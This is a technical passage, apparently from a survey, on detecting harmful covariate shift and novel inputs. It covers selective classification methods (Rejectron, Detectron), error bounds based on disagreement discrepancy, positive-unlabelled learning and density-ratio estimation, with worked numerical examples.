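For thresholds on one reading, with 5,000 inputs from each distribution and δ = 0.05, ε* is 0.131. For the linear classifier with d = 1,601 from the previous section, reducing ε* to 0.1 would take about 23 million inputs from each distribution. Part of this data requirement is unavoidable, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the sum of errors and rejections can't shrink faster than √(d/n), while ordinary learning achieves roughly d/n. For those classes, halving the sum takes four times as much data instead of twice as much.

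Computation is also an obstacle. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution, the artificial dataset has about 100 million examples. The proof also assumes a routine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors, but finding that classifier is intractable for many simple classes of classifiers.

A second version, URejectron, doesn't use the source labels. It looks for two classifiers in H that agree on the source and disagree on the target, which resembles the search that defines the HΔH-divergence. Its output works with any separately trained task model, but it can reject inputs that the source labels would have been enough to classify.

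Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified URejectron on handwritten letters, training a domain classifier once and rejecting the inputs it scored as most typical of the target. In one target sample, half the images were near-identical copies of letters that a task model had misclassified. In the other, half were capitals, while all the training letters were lower-case. With a suitable cutoff, the method rejected few source letters and left few errors in both cases. SelectiveNet, a network that learns from source data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.8% on the sample with capitals and 77% on the one with copied mistakes. A method that doesn't use the target sample can't detect that one mistake occurs in it thousands of times.

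The guarantee requires f to be in H and to stay the same on both distributions, so the joint error λ must be zero. If the best classifier in H misclassifies up to a fraction η of each distribution, no method can guarantee that both the target errors and the source rejections stay below √(η/8). For η = 2%, that limit is 5%.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole sample

A monitor often has to decide whether to trust the model on the target sample as a whole. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that either rejects the entire sample or accepts it and returns a classifier. Two conditions must hold, each with high probability:

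- If the learner accepts, the classifier's target error is at most ε.
- If the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

When no classifier in H is perfect on both distributions, the first condition allows an error of ε plus a constant multiple of λ. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this dependence on λ.

Computing the HΔH-divergence takes too long, so they wanted algorithms that run in a reasonable time. One of their methods compares moments, the averages of products of up to k measurements. It rejects the target sample if any moment differs noticeably from its source value. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the source labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the prediction. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if enough moments match, two polynomials that are close on the source are also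 close on the target. With 100 measurements and k = 4, there are about 4.6 million moments to check.

Their other method is closer to Rejectron. For a flat boundary through the origin, the source labels determine the boundary's direction to within a small angle. Two candidates could then label an input differently only if it lies near the boundary, so the learner accepts if few target inputs lie there. For flat boundaries in general position, Klivans and colleagues combine the two methods. The combination takes time of about d^(log 1/ε) for d measurements, compared with about d^(1/ε²) for moments alone.

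These results require a known, well-behaved source distribution, such as a normal one, but assume nothing about the target distribution. Even under a normal source distribution, certifying a model can take much longer than training it. For convex sets, known algorithms learn in time of order 2^√d, ignoring smaller factors, while any learner that meets the two conditions needs time exponential in d.

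The second condition doesn't cover harmless shifts, so a valid learner may reject all of them. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that the original algorithms could reject after a tiny change, and gives versions that tolerate small ones. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) goes further for some classes, with learners that accept any target distribution that is neither too spread out nor too concentrated in thin slices. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to models that predict numbers.

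Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that rejecting whole samples is computationally as hard as rejecting single inputs when the developer knows nothing about the source distribution. Their proof turns a rejection into a domain classifier. A learner that accepts source samples of m inputs but rejects target samples can tell the two kinds of sample apart, so some test on a single input must beat chance by a margin of order 1/m. The proof combines many of these weak domain classifiers to divide the inputs into regions. In each region, either the learner accepts or nearly all the inputs come from one distribution. The final classifier rejects the regions that contain almost only target inputs.

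For flat boundaries, this equivalence implies that an efficient learner would also provide an efficient way to learn logical formulas in disjunctive normal form, a problem that has been open for decades. Klivans and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the learner query the labels of inputs it chooses before it receives the target sample. With these queries, their method learns flat boundaries efficiently without any assumptions about either distribution.

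### Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, adapted Rejectron to neural networks and decision trees. They identified three practical problems with Rejectron: it handles only two classes, its artificial dataset grows with the square of the sample size, and it has no protection against overfitting. Their method, Detectron, tests the target sample as a whole.

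With two classes, flipping the label is enough to train a classifier to disagree. With K classes, Detectron needs a loss that penalizes the task model's answer without favouring any particular alternative. If g(x) gives class k the probability g_k, the disagreement loss is

−(1/(K − 1)) × Σ log g_k, summed over every class k except the one the task model predicts.

The disagreement loss is smallest when g gives the task model's answer a probability of zero and divides the rest equally among the other classes. The total loss is the usual cross-entropy on the labelled source inputs plus w times the disagreement loss on the m target inputs, where w = 1/(m + 1). If each correct source answer were worth 1 point and each disagreement w points, disagreeing on all m target inputs would earn less than one correct source answer. This weight replaces Rejectron's copies of the source data. But cross-entropy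 doesn't count correct answers, so the weight alone can't guarantee that g remains accurate on the source data.

The full procedure is:

1. Set aside source inputs that the task model did not train on.
2. Start a new classifier from the task model's weights and train it with the combined loss. Stop early if its accuracy on source validation data falls by more than 5%.
3. Remove the target inputs on which it contradicts the task model, and train another classifier on the rest. Repeat with up to five classifiers.
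4. Record the share of target inputs that at least one classifier contradicts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a hundred times, each time using m of the set-aside source inputs in place of the target sample. Raise an alarm if the target's share exceeds the 95th percentile of these results.

The test measures disagreement on the same inputs the classifiers were trained on, which inflates the disagreement rate. The calibration runs are inflated in the same way, so the comparison is still fair, as in a permutation test that retrains the classifier for each permutation. Detectron can therefore use the whole target sample for both training and testing. With only 100 calibration runs, the threshold is imprecise, and the true false-alarm rate varies around the intended 5% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

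For each input, a variant averages the class probabilities of the task model and the new classifiers and computes the entropy of that average. It then compares the entropies of target and source inputs with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and raises an alarm if the test result is more extreme than in 95% of the calibration runs.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested three shifts. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 new photographs that closely resemble those in CIFAR-10, yet the task model's accuracy falls from 87% to 77% on it. On images of tissue from another hospital, accuracy falls from 93% to 81%. On heart-disease records from other patient databases, the AUC of a boosted-tree model falls from 0.88 to 0.70. The table gives the share of 100 random target samples in which each test detected the shift, at a 5% false-alarm rate:

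| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 inputs | 20 | 50 | Tissue, 10 | 50 | Heart records, 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Deep-kernel MMD | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Task model's probabilities, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Entropy of an ordinary ensemble | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
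| Detectron, disagreement | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

With 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, neither the domain classifier nor the deep-kernel test did better than a test that ignores the data. The domain classifier had to learn from half of each small sample, a handicap it also had in *Failing Loudly*. On the heart records, where boosted trees need less data, the domain classifier matched Detectron once it had about 40 records.

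The ordinary ensemble is the most informative comparison because its networks differ only in their random seeds and were not trained to disagree. With 10 or 20 photographs from CIFAR-10.1, it was almost as good as Detectron, given standard errors of about 0.05. Training for disagreement clearly helped with 50 photographs, and it helped with as few as 10 tissue images. The kernel test's power on CIFAR-10.1 fell as the sample grew, which is odd because power should rise with sample size.

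All three shifts reduced the task model's performance. The table therefore shows that Detectron is sensitive to harmful shifts, but it contains no harmless shift that Detectron should have ignored. Some evidence suggests that the disagreements are related to errors. On CIFAR-10.1, the task model's accuracy on the remaining images rose as Ginsberg and colleagues added classifiers and removed the disputed images.

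They note that the test may miss harmful shifts if H is too simple to contain the true labelling function. In their illustration, the true boundary is a curve, and no two straight lines that fit the source disagree on the shifted points. If H is too flexible, classifiers that fit the source can disagree even about nearby inputs, so almost any shift counts as harmful. Training must also stop before the classifiers learn to contradict the task model on every input, shifted or not. The method covers only classification and takes more computation than tests that use a fixed model. They also warn that an alarm could lead a hospital to withhold a model from some patients when it should instead collect more representative data.

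To avoid retraining, *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (Saragih, Cao and Balaji, 2025) trains a generative model to produce the weights of new classifiers. The paper applies this method to detecting harmful shift and reports that it beats the closest comparable baseline.

### Bounding the error with a critic

Detectron gives an alarm, but a developer may want to know how large the target error could be. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, the critic, for this purpose. They define the disagreement discrepancy between the task model h and a critic c as

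Δ(h, c) = ε_T(h, c) − ε_S(h, c),

the rate at which the two disagree on the target minus the rate at which they disagree on the source. If c is the true labelling function f, these rates are the model's errors, so

ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, f).

Nobody can compute Δ(h, f) without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg search for the critic with the largest discrepancy and assume that f does no more damage than this critic. Under that assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ, the target error is at most

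measured source error + measured discrepancy + √( (n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ),

where n_S and n_T are the sample sizes.

Suppose h is wrong on 5% of source inputs, and the critic contradicts it on 6% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs. With 5,000 inputs from each distribution and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.05 + (0.30 − 0.06) + 0.039, or about 33%. The sampling term, 0.039, is small because it covers one chosen critic rather than every pair in H. For the same reason, the developer should measure the disagreements on inputs that the critic did not train on.

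The critics are linear classifiers on the features or outputs of a network trained on the source. Across a wide range of image datasets, the bound held in almost every case and stayed informative even when accuracy had dropped by 70%. Rosenfeld and Garg compared it with methods that estimate accuracy without a bound. Their estimates were accurate on average but often too optimistic, especially when the true error was high.

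Unlike Rejectron, this search doesn't require the critic to fit the source labels. In the running example with threshold critics, the critic with the largest discrepancy always predicts 0. It disagrees with the task model on 50% of the source readings and 84.1% of the target readings, which gives a bound of 34.1% before sampling error. If the correct label is 1 for readings above 0 and 0 otherwise, the task model's true target error is zero.

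Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption about f is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. Training features to defeat a domain classifier can violate this assumption. In the earlier example from Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, the source and target features have the same distribution. Any critic that uses those features therefore disagrees with the model equally often on both, and the measured discrepancy is about zero. If the model has no source errors, the bound is then close to 0%, even though the model is wrong about every target input.

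### Decision loss and model confidence

Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences That Affect Decision Making*, also use the name H-divergence, but for a different quantity from Ben-David and colleagues' measure. Let L(P) be the smallest average loss that any single decision can achieve when the inputs come from P. One version of their divergence is

L(½P + ½Q) − min[L(P), L(Q)],

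where ½P + ½Q is an equal mixture of the two distributions.

For example, suppose the task is to forecast a reading with a single number under squared-error loss. The best forecast is the mean, and its expected loss is the variance. For N(0,1) and N(1,1), both variances are 1 and the variance of the mixture is 1.25, so the divergence is 0.25. If the target distribution had heavier tails but the same mean and variance as the source, the divergence would be zero, because the best forecast and its expected loss would stay the same.

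The divergence needs no assumption about the true labelling function, but it measures harm to the task only if the loss measures that harm. Ginsberg and colleagues tested a version whose loss measures how well an autoencoder reconstructs the inputs. A change in background can affect that loss without affecting the task. With 50 inputs per sample, the test detected the shift in 4% of the CIFAR-10.1 samples and 37% of the samples from the heart records. Ginsberg and colleagues attribute these weak results to the difficulty of training autoencoders on so few inputs.

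Guan and Zhou propose a score that needs less computation, based on the change in confidence that distinguished their two hospitals. The score relies on a model becoming less confident when it becomes less accurate, which can fail to happen even in one dimension. In the earlier example, the correct label is 1 only between 0 and 2. If the model is more confident the further a reading lies from its threshold of 0, then a one-unit rise in the readings increases both its average confidence and its error.

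### A labelling function outside the class

An example with a larger shift shows how much the other methods depend on the choice of H. Source readings follow N(0,1), target readings follow N(5,1), and the task model predicts 1 for readings above 0. The correct label is 1 only for readings between 0 and 4. Only about 3 in 100,000 source readings exceed 4, so a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none and the model will appear perfect, but it is wrong on 84.1% of target readings.

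| Method | What it assumes about the true labels | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Rejectron with thresholds | A threshold gives the correct labels | Accepts nearly every target reading |
| Rejectron with intervals | An interval gives the correct labels | Rejects about 96% of target readings |
| Moment comparison | Some classifier in H has a low error on both distributions | Rejects the sample, because the mean has changed |
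| Detectron with thresholds | Some threshold that fits the source would contradict a failing model | Raises no alarm |
| Disagreement discrepancy with threshold critics | The true labels do no more damage than the worst critic | Gives a bound of about 50%, below the true error |

Replacing thresholds with intervals makes Rejectron safe here, because H then contains the correct labeling function. But if the correct label were 1 for every reading above 0, Rejectron with intervals would still reject 96% of the readings, even though the task model would make no errors on the target. As in the impossibility results, only target labels could distinguish the two cases.

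### Labelling the most unusual inputs

*Failing Loudly* suggests using a small number of target labels. Rabanser and colleagues ask an expert to label the target inputs that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target, then compare the task model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the source. If accuracy is much lower on the target inputs, they treat the shift as harmful. The heuristic assumes that the model fails where the inputs look least like the source.

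The three cases of a one-unit shift from the previous section show how well this works. The most target-like tenth of the readings are those above 2.28:

| Case | Error on the most target-like tenth | Error on the whole target |
|---|---|---|
| Readings rise, label 1 above 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Readings rise, label 1 from 0 to 2 | 100% | 15.9% |
| Faulty sensor, label 1 from 1 to 3 after the fault | 23% | 36.4% |

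The heuristic classifies all three shifts correctly because the source error is at most 2.3%. But it greatly overstates the error in the second case and understates it in the third, where most of the mistakes are on ordinary readings between 0 and 1. The developer can correct the estimate by also labelling a random sample of the remaining inputs and weighting each group by its share of all the inputs. In the third case, the error is 22.8% on the tenth labelled first and 37.9% on the rest, so the overall error is 0.1 × 22.8% + 0.9 × 37.9% = 36.4%.

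## Scoring single inputs as out-of-distribution

A developer could use the domain classifier to score every input as it arrives, instead of labelling a few target-like inputs. The highest-scoring inputs would go to a person and the rest to the task model. But the classifier learned to tell two populations apart, so a high score doesn't always mean the input itself is unusual.

### From a score to a density ratio

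An input's score, corrected for sample sizes, gives the density ratio q(x)/p(x) only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of held-out inputs with a score of 0.9 come from the target. Small errors in the score change the ratio most when the score is near 1. With balanced samples, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a ratio of 9 and a score of 0.99 to a ratio of 99.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, note that logistic regression gives well-calibrated probabilities, while naive Bayes, decision trees and support vector machines often don't. Two common remedies are Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve that converts scores to probabilities, and isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve of any shape. Both need held-out inputs of known origin, which the developer always has here.

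Even with perfect calibration and a large population shift, it can be unclear which distribution most single inputs came from. In the running example, a test on enough readings will almost certainly detect the one-unit error, but a reading of 1 has only a 0.62 probability of coming from the target. More data makes the test more powerful but doesn't change that probability, because both distributions often produce readings near 1.

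Conversely, a few inputs can be extreme even when the population as a whole has barely shifted. Suppose one target reading in a thousand comes from a sensor that reads six units too high, and the rest are normal. The best possible domain classifier is right only 50.05% of the time, and the binomial test would need about 6 million held-out inputs for 80% power. A permutation test that counts only extreme readings would still need several thousand. But a single reading of 6 is about 66,000 times as likely under the target as under the source.

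### Mixtures of ordinary and novel inputs

Most target samples contain many ordinary inputs and some novel ones. Let π be the share of novel inputs, called the contamination fraction, and let r(x) be their density. If the ordinary inputs still follow the source distribution, then

q(x) = (1 − π) p(x) + π r(x).

Dividing by p(x) gives

q(x)/p(x) = (1 − π) + π × r(x)/p(x).

The domain classifier estimates the left side, which increases with r(x)/p(x) whenever π is above zero. Ranking inputs by the classifier's score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how much more likely they are to be novel than ordinary. The developer doesn't need any inputs labelled "novel" or the value of π.

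The scores themselves do depend on π. The table assumes balanced samples and a perfect domain classifier, and the probabilities are for an input from the target sample:

| r(x)/p(x) | Score, π = 0.1 | Probability of being novel | Score, π = 0.01 | Probability of being novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
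| 100 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

An input that could only be ordinary still scores 0.47 when π is 0.1, because 90% of the target sample is ordinary too. A score of 0.5 doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of being novel. A target input with that score has a 10% chance of being novel when π is 0.1, but only a 1% chance when π is 0.01. The score also depends on the sample sizes. With nine source inputs for every target input instead of one, the same input would score 0.1.

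Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, built a theory of detection on this relation. Suppose a detector may flag at most a share α of source inputs. If it uses this whole allowance, the share of target inputs it flags is

(1 − π)α + π × (share of novel inputs flagged).

Only the last term can vary, so the detector that flags the most target inputs also flags the most novel ones. The developer can therefore train a detector to tell source inputs from target inputs and get the best detector of novel inputs, whatever their distribution.

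When π is small, a small error in the detector can make it miss many more novel inputs. If a detector flags one percentage point less of the target sample than the best detector at the same false-alarm rate, it may flag 1/π percentage points less of the novel inputs. That is 10 points when π is 0.1, and could be all of the novel inputs when π is 0.01.

### Why the source density alone is not enough

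A common alternative uses only the source sample and flags inputs where p(x) is low. Blanchard and colleagues show that this is optimal if novel inputs are spread evenly over the region where source inputs occur, which is rarely true.

Suppose that 10% of target readings come from sensors stuck near zero, and that these readings are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Readings near zero are the most common in the source, so a detector that flags low-density inputs ranks the stuck readings as the least unusual. Its AUC for telling them from the other readings is 0.06. The density ratio gives an AUC of 0.94, because the target sample contains nearly twice as many readings close to zero as the source would produce. A single stuck reading would not create a visible excess, so it would look ordinary.

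When π is zero, the target sample contains no information about novel inputs, and the domain classifier can do no better than chance. In experiments on 18 datasets, with density estimates instead of a trained classifier, the average AUC fell from 0.85 at π = 0.5 to 0.70 at π = 0.1 and 0.51 at π = 0.

Blanchard and colleagues address this by adding artificial points, spread evenly over the input space, to the target sample. If the target sample has no novel inputs, the classifier learns to separate source inputs from the artificial points, so it flags inputs in regions where source inputs are rare. If there are many novel inputs, they influence the classifier more than the artificial points do. With as many artificial points as target inputs, the average AUC at π = 0 was 0.69.

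### Choosing a threshold

To set a false-alarm rate, the developer needs only source inputs that the classifier did not train on. With 999 of them, the developer can flag each new input that scores above the 50th highest of their scores. This gives a false-alarm rate of 5% on average, because a new source input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The scores don't have to be calibrated, since only their order matters.

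When a detector has a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of its flags that are wrong can be much higher than 5%. Suppose 10% of target readings come from sensors that read one unit too high. Only 25.9% of these faulty readings exceed 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. Among 10,000 target readings, the detector flags 450 ordinary ones and 259 faulty ones, so 63% of the flags are wrong. No other detector with the same false-alarm rate does better, because the two kinds of reading overlap too much.

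The share of flags that are wrong is

α(1 − π) / (share of target inputs flagged).

The developer can observe the denominator, here 7.1%, so even without knowing π, they can tell that at most about 70% of the flags are wrong. Blanchard and colleagues tighten this limit with a lower bound on π.

All of this assumes that the ordinary part of the target follows the source distribution. If every sensor has drifted up by one unit, and that drift doesn't count as novel, the same threshold flags 25.9% of ordinary target readings instead of 5%. The ranking also fails, because a high score may reflect the drift rather than novelty. In a related case, which *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* calls particularly challenging, the labelled examples of a class are a biased sample of that class. Correcting for the bias requires a further assumption about how it arose.

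### When the data determine π

Converting a score into the probability that a target input is novel requires π:

P(novel | x) = 1 − (1 − π) × p(x)/q(x).

Even unlimited data may not determine π. Suppose 10% of target inputs are novel, but half of these follow the source distribution. The target distribution would be the same if only 5% of inputs were novel and none of those followed the source distribution, so no method can distinguish the two cases from the data.

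Blanchard and colleagues therefore define π as the smallest share of novel inputs that could explain the difference between P and Q. Under this definition, r contains no hidden portion of p, so r(x)/p(x) comes arbitrarily close to zero somewhere. The ratio q(x)/p(x) approaches 1 − π, its lowest possible value, where r(x)/p(x) approaches zero. If the novel inputs include a hidden portion of p, the estimate of π is still a lower bound on their true share.

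For any set of inputs B, the target contains at least a share 1 − π of what the source would put there. This gives

π ≥ 1 − Q(B)/P(B).

The best B contains many ordinary inputs and almost no novel ones. In the example with 10% of readings one unit too high, the lowest readings are the least likely to be faulty. The table shows what the developer would estimate from 5,000 readings of each kind:

| Set B | Share of source | Share of target | Average estimate of π | Standard error |
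|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings below 0 | 50.0% | 46.6% | 0.068 | 0.019 |
| Readings below −1 | 15.9% | 14.5% | 0.086 | 0.043 |
| Readings below −2 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.094 | 0.12 |

A smaller B brings the average estimate closer to the true value of 0.1, but the random error soon exceeds the quantity itself.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) automates this choice with a method called best bin estimation. It ranks held-out inputs by the classifier's score and tries every cutoff. For each one, it computes the ratio Q(B)/P(B) on the ordinary side and adds a penalty that grows as P(B) shrinks. It then picks the cutoff with the lowest total and uses the ratio there, without the penalty, as its estimate of 1 − π. In this example, with a failure probability of 0.1 in the penalty, the method would typically use readings below about 0.5 and put π near 0.055, roughly half its true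 value. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026). *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin, 2018) also reduces each input to a classifier's score, but then applies estimators developed for testing many hypotheses at once.

Underestimates of π are hard to avoid. Blanchard and colleagues give a lower confidence bound on π that holds for all distributions, and an estimator that converges to π as the samples grow. They also prove that no useful upper bound can hold for all distributions, because novel inputs can be arbitrarily similar to ordinary ones. Checking whether the lower bound is above zero serves as a two-sample test, since a positive bound shows that the sample contains novel inputs, but a bound of zero doesn't rule them out.

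### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

The same problem arises when someone has examples of one class and a mixed, unlabelled collection. Elkan and Noto wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialized database. They had 2,453 records from that database and 4,906 others from a general one, 348 of which turned out to belong. Nobody had compiled a list of proteins that did not belong. Researchers in this area call the known class "positive", so the source inputs are the positive examples here, even though a positive result from a detector usually means an alarm.

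Elkan and Noto assume that every positive example has the same probability c of being labelled. Let g(x) be the probability that an example is labelled, which a classifier can learn by separating labelled from unlabelled examples. An example is labelled only if it is positive and was selected, so g(x) = c × P(positive | x), and dividing g(x) by c gives the probability that the example is positive. For an unlabelled example, the probability is

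(1 − c)/c × g(x)/[1 − g(x)].

For source and target samples, g(x) is one minus the domain classifier's score. With balanced samples and π = 0.1, the pool contains 1.9 ordinary inputs for every source input, so c = 1/1.9 = 0.526. An input with r(x)/p(x) = 20 has g(x) = 0.256, and the formula gives it a 31% probability of being ordinary. This matches the 69% probability of being novel in the earlier table.

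Elkan and Noto recommend estimating c as the average of g(x) over held-out labelled examples. In a simulation with two normal distributions, only 20 such examples gave an estimate of 0.193, and the true value was 0.2. But the average equals c only if no labelled example could also have come from the other class. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017). If 10% of target readings are one unit too high, for example, c is 0.526 but the average of g(x) is 0.502. Using that average as c would imply that only 0.7% of the readings are faulty.

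Elkan and Noto also distinguish two ways of collecting the data. If someone draws one sample and then labels part of it, they consider the share of positives identifiable. The share is not identifiable if the labelled and unlabelled samples are drawn separately, as source and target samples are. Blanchard and colleagues' condition on r makes it identifiable in this second case.

### Networks that memorise the target sample

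When a target sample mixes ordinary and out-of-distribution inputs, most inputs labelled "target" look like inputs labelled "source". A simple classifier can't fit both labels, so it gives these inputs a probability in between. A large network can memorise which inputs were in the target sample and give even the ordinary ones scores near 1. Scoring only inputs the network did not train on removes this direct effect, but the memorised labels may still distort the scores of inputs similar to the memorised ones.

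Methods that correct for π can suffer from the same problem. Let a be the share of ordinary inputs that a detector flags and b the share of novel inputs it misses. Its error rate on the target is (1 − π)a + πb. Without labelled novel inputs, the developer can't measure b, but can calculate

πb = (share of target inputs not flagged) − (1 − π)(1 − a).

Suppose π is 0.1 and a network has memorised its training data, so it flags every target input and no source input. Then a is 0, and the formula gives πb = 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. The estimated error rate is therefore −90%, even though the network has learned nothing useful.

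Kiryo and colleagues replace the estimate of πb with zero whenever it is negative. During training, if the estimate on a small batch falls too far below zero, their algorithm reverses the update to undo some of the overfitting. They tested this on telling even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labelled and 59,900 unlabelled images. The network's loss on new images fell and then rose without the correction, but stayed low with it. The correction needs a value for π, and it limits memorisation but doesn't rule it out. The same negative estimates arise in *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026), which studies a related problem where the labels come from yes-or-no questions about groups of classes.

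A simpler defence is to stop training early. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, gave every target input the same arbitrary class label and continued training the task model on these inputs and the source sample. The network learned this label for novel inputs first and for ordinary ones much later, because the ordinary ones resembled source inputs with other labels. Țifrea and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on held-out source inputs was highest, and proved that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network on clustered data.

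Țifrea and colleagues also applied early stopping to an ordinary domain classifier. The classifier had an AUC of 1.00 when the novel images came from a very different dataset, but only 0.66 to 0.85 when they were unfamiliar classes from the same dataset. So early stopping doesn't make subtle novelties easy to detect. They say their own method is unsuited to very rare outliers, because it needs at least a few novel inputs in the target sample to learn from.

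### Samples that barely overlap

The density ratio is also hard to estimate when the two distributions are very different. A classifier can then label almost every input correctly even if its estimate of the ratio is poor, so high accuracy doesn't show that the estimate is good. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. They found that estimates became inaccurate when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions was above about 20 nats. This divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio for inputs from one of the distributions, and is in nats when the logarithm is natural.

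Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 have a divergence of 20 nats when their means are 6.3 units apart. The best classifier is then right 99.9% of the time. With a hundred readings from each distribution, the samples usually don't overlap, so a boundary anywhere in the gap separates them. Logistic regression can then always improve its fit by making the scores more extreme, so the data don't determine how extreme they should be.

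Rhodes and colleagues replace this one easy classification problem with several harder ones. They create intermediate samples between source and target, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiply the estimated ratios:

q/p = (m₁/p) × (m₂/m₁) × … × (q/mₖ),

where m₁ to mₖ are the intermediate densities. The intermediate densities cancel, as in a telescoping sum. To create an intermediate input, they combine a random source input x₀ and target input x₁ as √(1 − t²) x₀ + t x₁, with t between 0 and 1.

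Suppose the target readings are eight units too high. Setting t to ¼, ½ and ¾ produces normal distributions with means 2, 4 and 6. Each of the four classifiers then compares distributions two units apart and can be right at most 84% of the time, so there are enough readings near each boundary to estimate how fast the ratio changes. The logarithms of the four ratios are 2x − 2, 2x − 6, 2x − 10 and 2x − 14, which add up to the correct 8x − 32.

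In a one-dimensional test with one very narrow and one broad normal distribution, the telescoping method did better with 100 samples than a single classifier with 100,000. It also remained accurate on a problem with 320 variables and a divergence of 80 nats.

However, each classifier trains on inputs from only two neighbouring distributions, while the product requires all of them to score the same input, which may lie far from the inputs some of them trained on. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this to be a problem in their experiments, but *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that the method fails to learn the distribution of images more complicated than handwritten digits. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) instead proposes multinomial logistic regression, which separates several distributions at once.

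A detector can often work even with a poor estimate of the ratio. It should flag an input that the source almost never produces, whether the ratio is a thousand or a million. The exact value matters more when the developer uses the ratio as a weight.

### Reweighting the source sample

The developer can also use the density ratio, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), to weight the source examples when retraining the task model, as Bickel and colleagues did. Bayram and Ahmed note that under covariate shift this weighting can make learning consistent, meaning that with enough data the model approaches the best one for the target.

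A few examples with large weights can dominate the average, which reduces the amount of useful data. A standard approximation of the effective sample size is the number of examples divided by the average of w(x)² over the source. When the target readings are one unit higher, 10,000 source examples are equivalent to about 3,700 equally weighted ones. At two units they are equivalent to about 180, and at three units to about one.

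Reweighting can't make up for inputs that the source never produces. If all the novel inputs are of this kind, every source example gets the same weight, 1 − π, and the retrained model is the same as the original.

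## Where the unlabelled data comes from, and how much it helps

A detector needs auxiliary data to contrast with the source sample so that it can learn what a novel input looks like. Developers can get this data from three places. Before deployment, they can download a large unrelated collection, such as images from the web, to stand in for inputs the model might receive. After deployment, they can save the inputs the model does receive. Or they can wait for the batch they want to judge and train a detector on that batch.

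A downloaded collection may look nothing like the novel inputs that arrive later. The stream contains the kinds of novel input the model has received so far, mixed with ordinary ones in an unknown proportion π. A detector trained on the batch itself doesn't have to recognize outliers unlike those it was trained on, but the developer must train a new detector for each batch, and the batch may contain too few novel inputs to learn from.

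A small example shows what can go wrong when later outliers differ from the auxiliary data. Ordinary readings follow N(0,1), and the developer trains the best possible domain classifier to separate them from one of two auxiliary samples. The table gives its AUC for three kinds of faulty sensor:

| Auxiliary sample | Four units too high | Four units too low | Stuck near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings four units too high | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
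| Readings spread evenly from −10 to 10 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.06 |

The first classifier learned to treat high readings as suspicious, so it ranks low readings as the most ordinary. The second detects both large errors but misses the stuck sensors, as does any detector based on the source density.

### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used a downloaded collection to make the task model itself a better detector. A standard baseline flags inputs for which the task model's highest class probability is low. It often fails because networks can be confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. Outlier Exposure continues the task model's training with the loss

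average over source inputs of −log f_y(x) + λ × average over auxiliary inputs of −(1/K) Σ log f_k(x),

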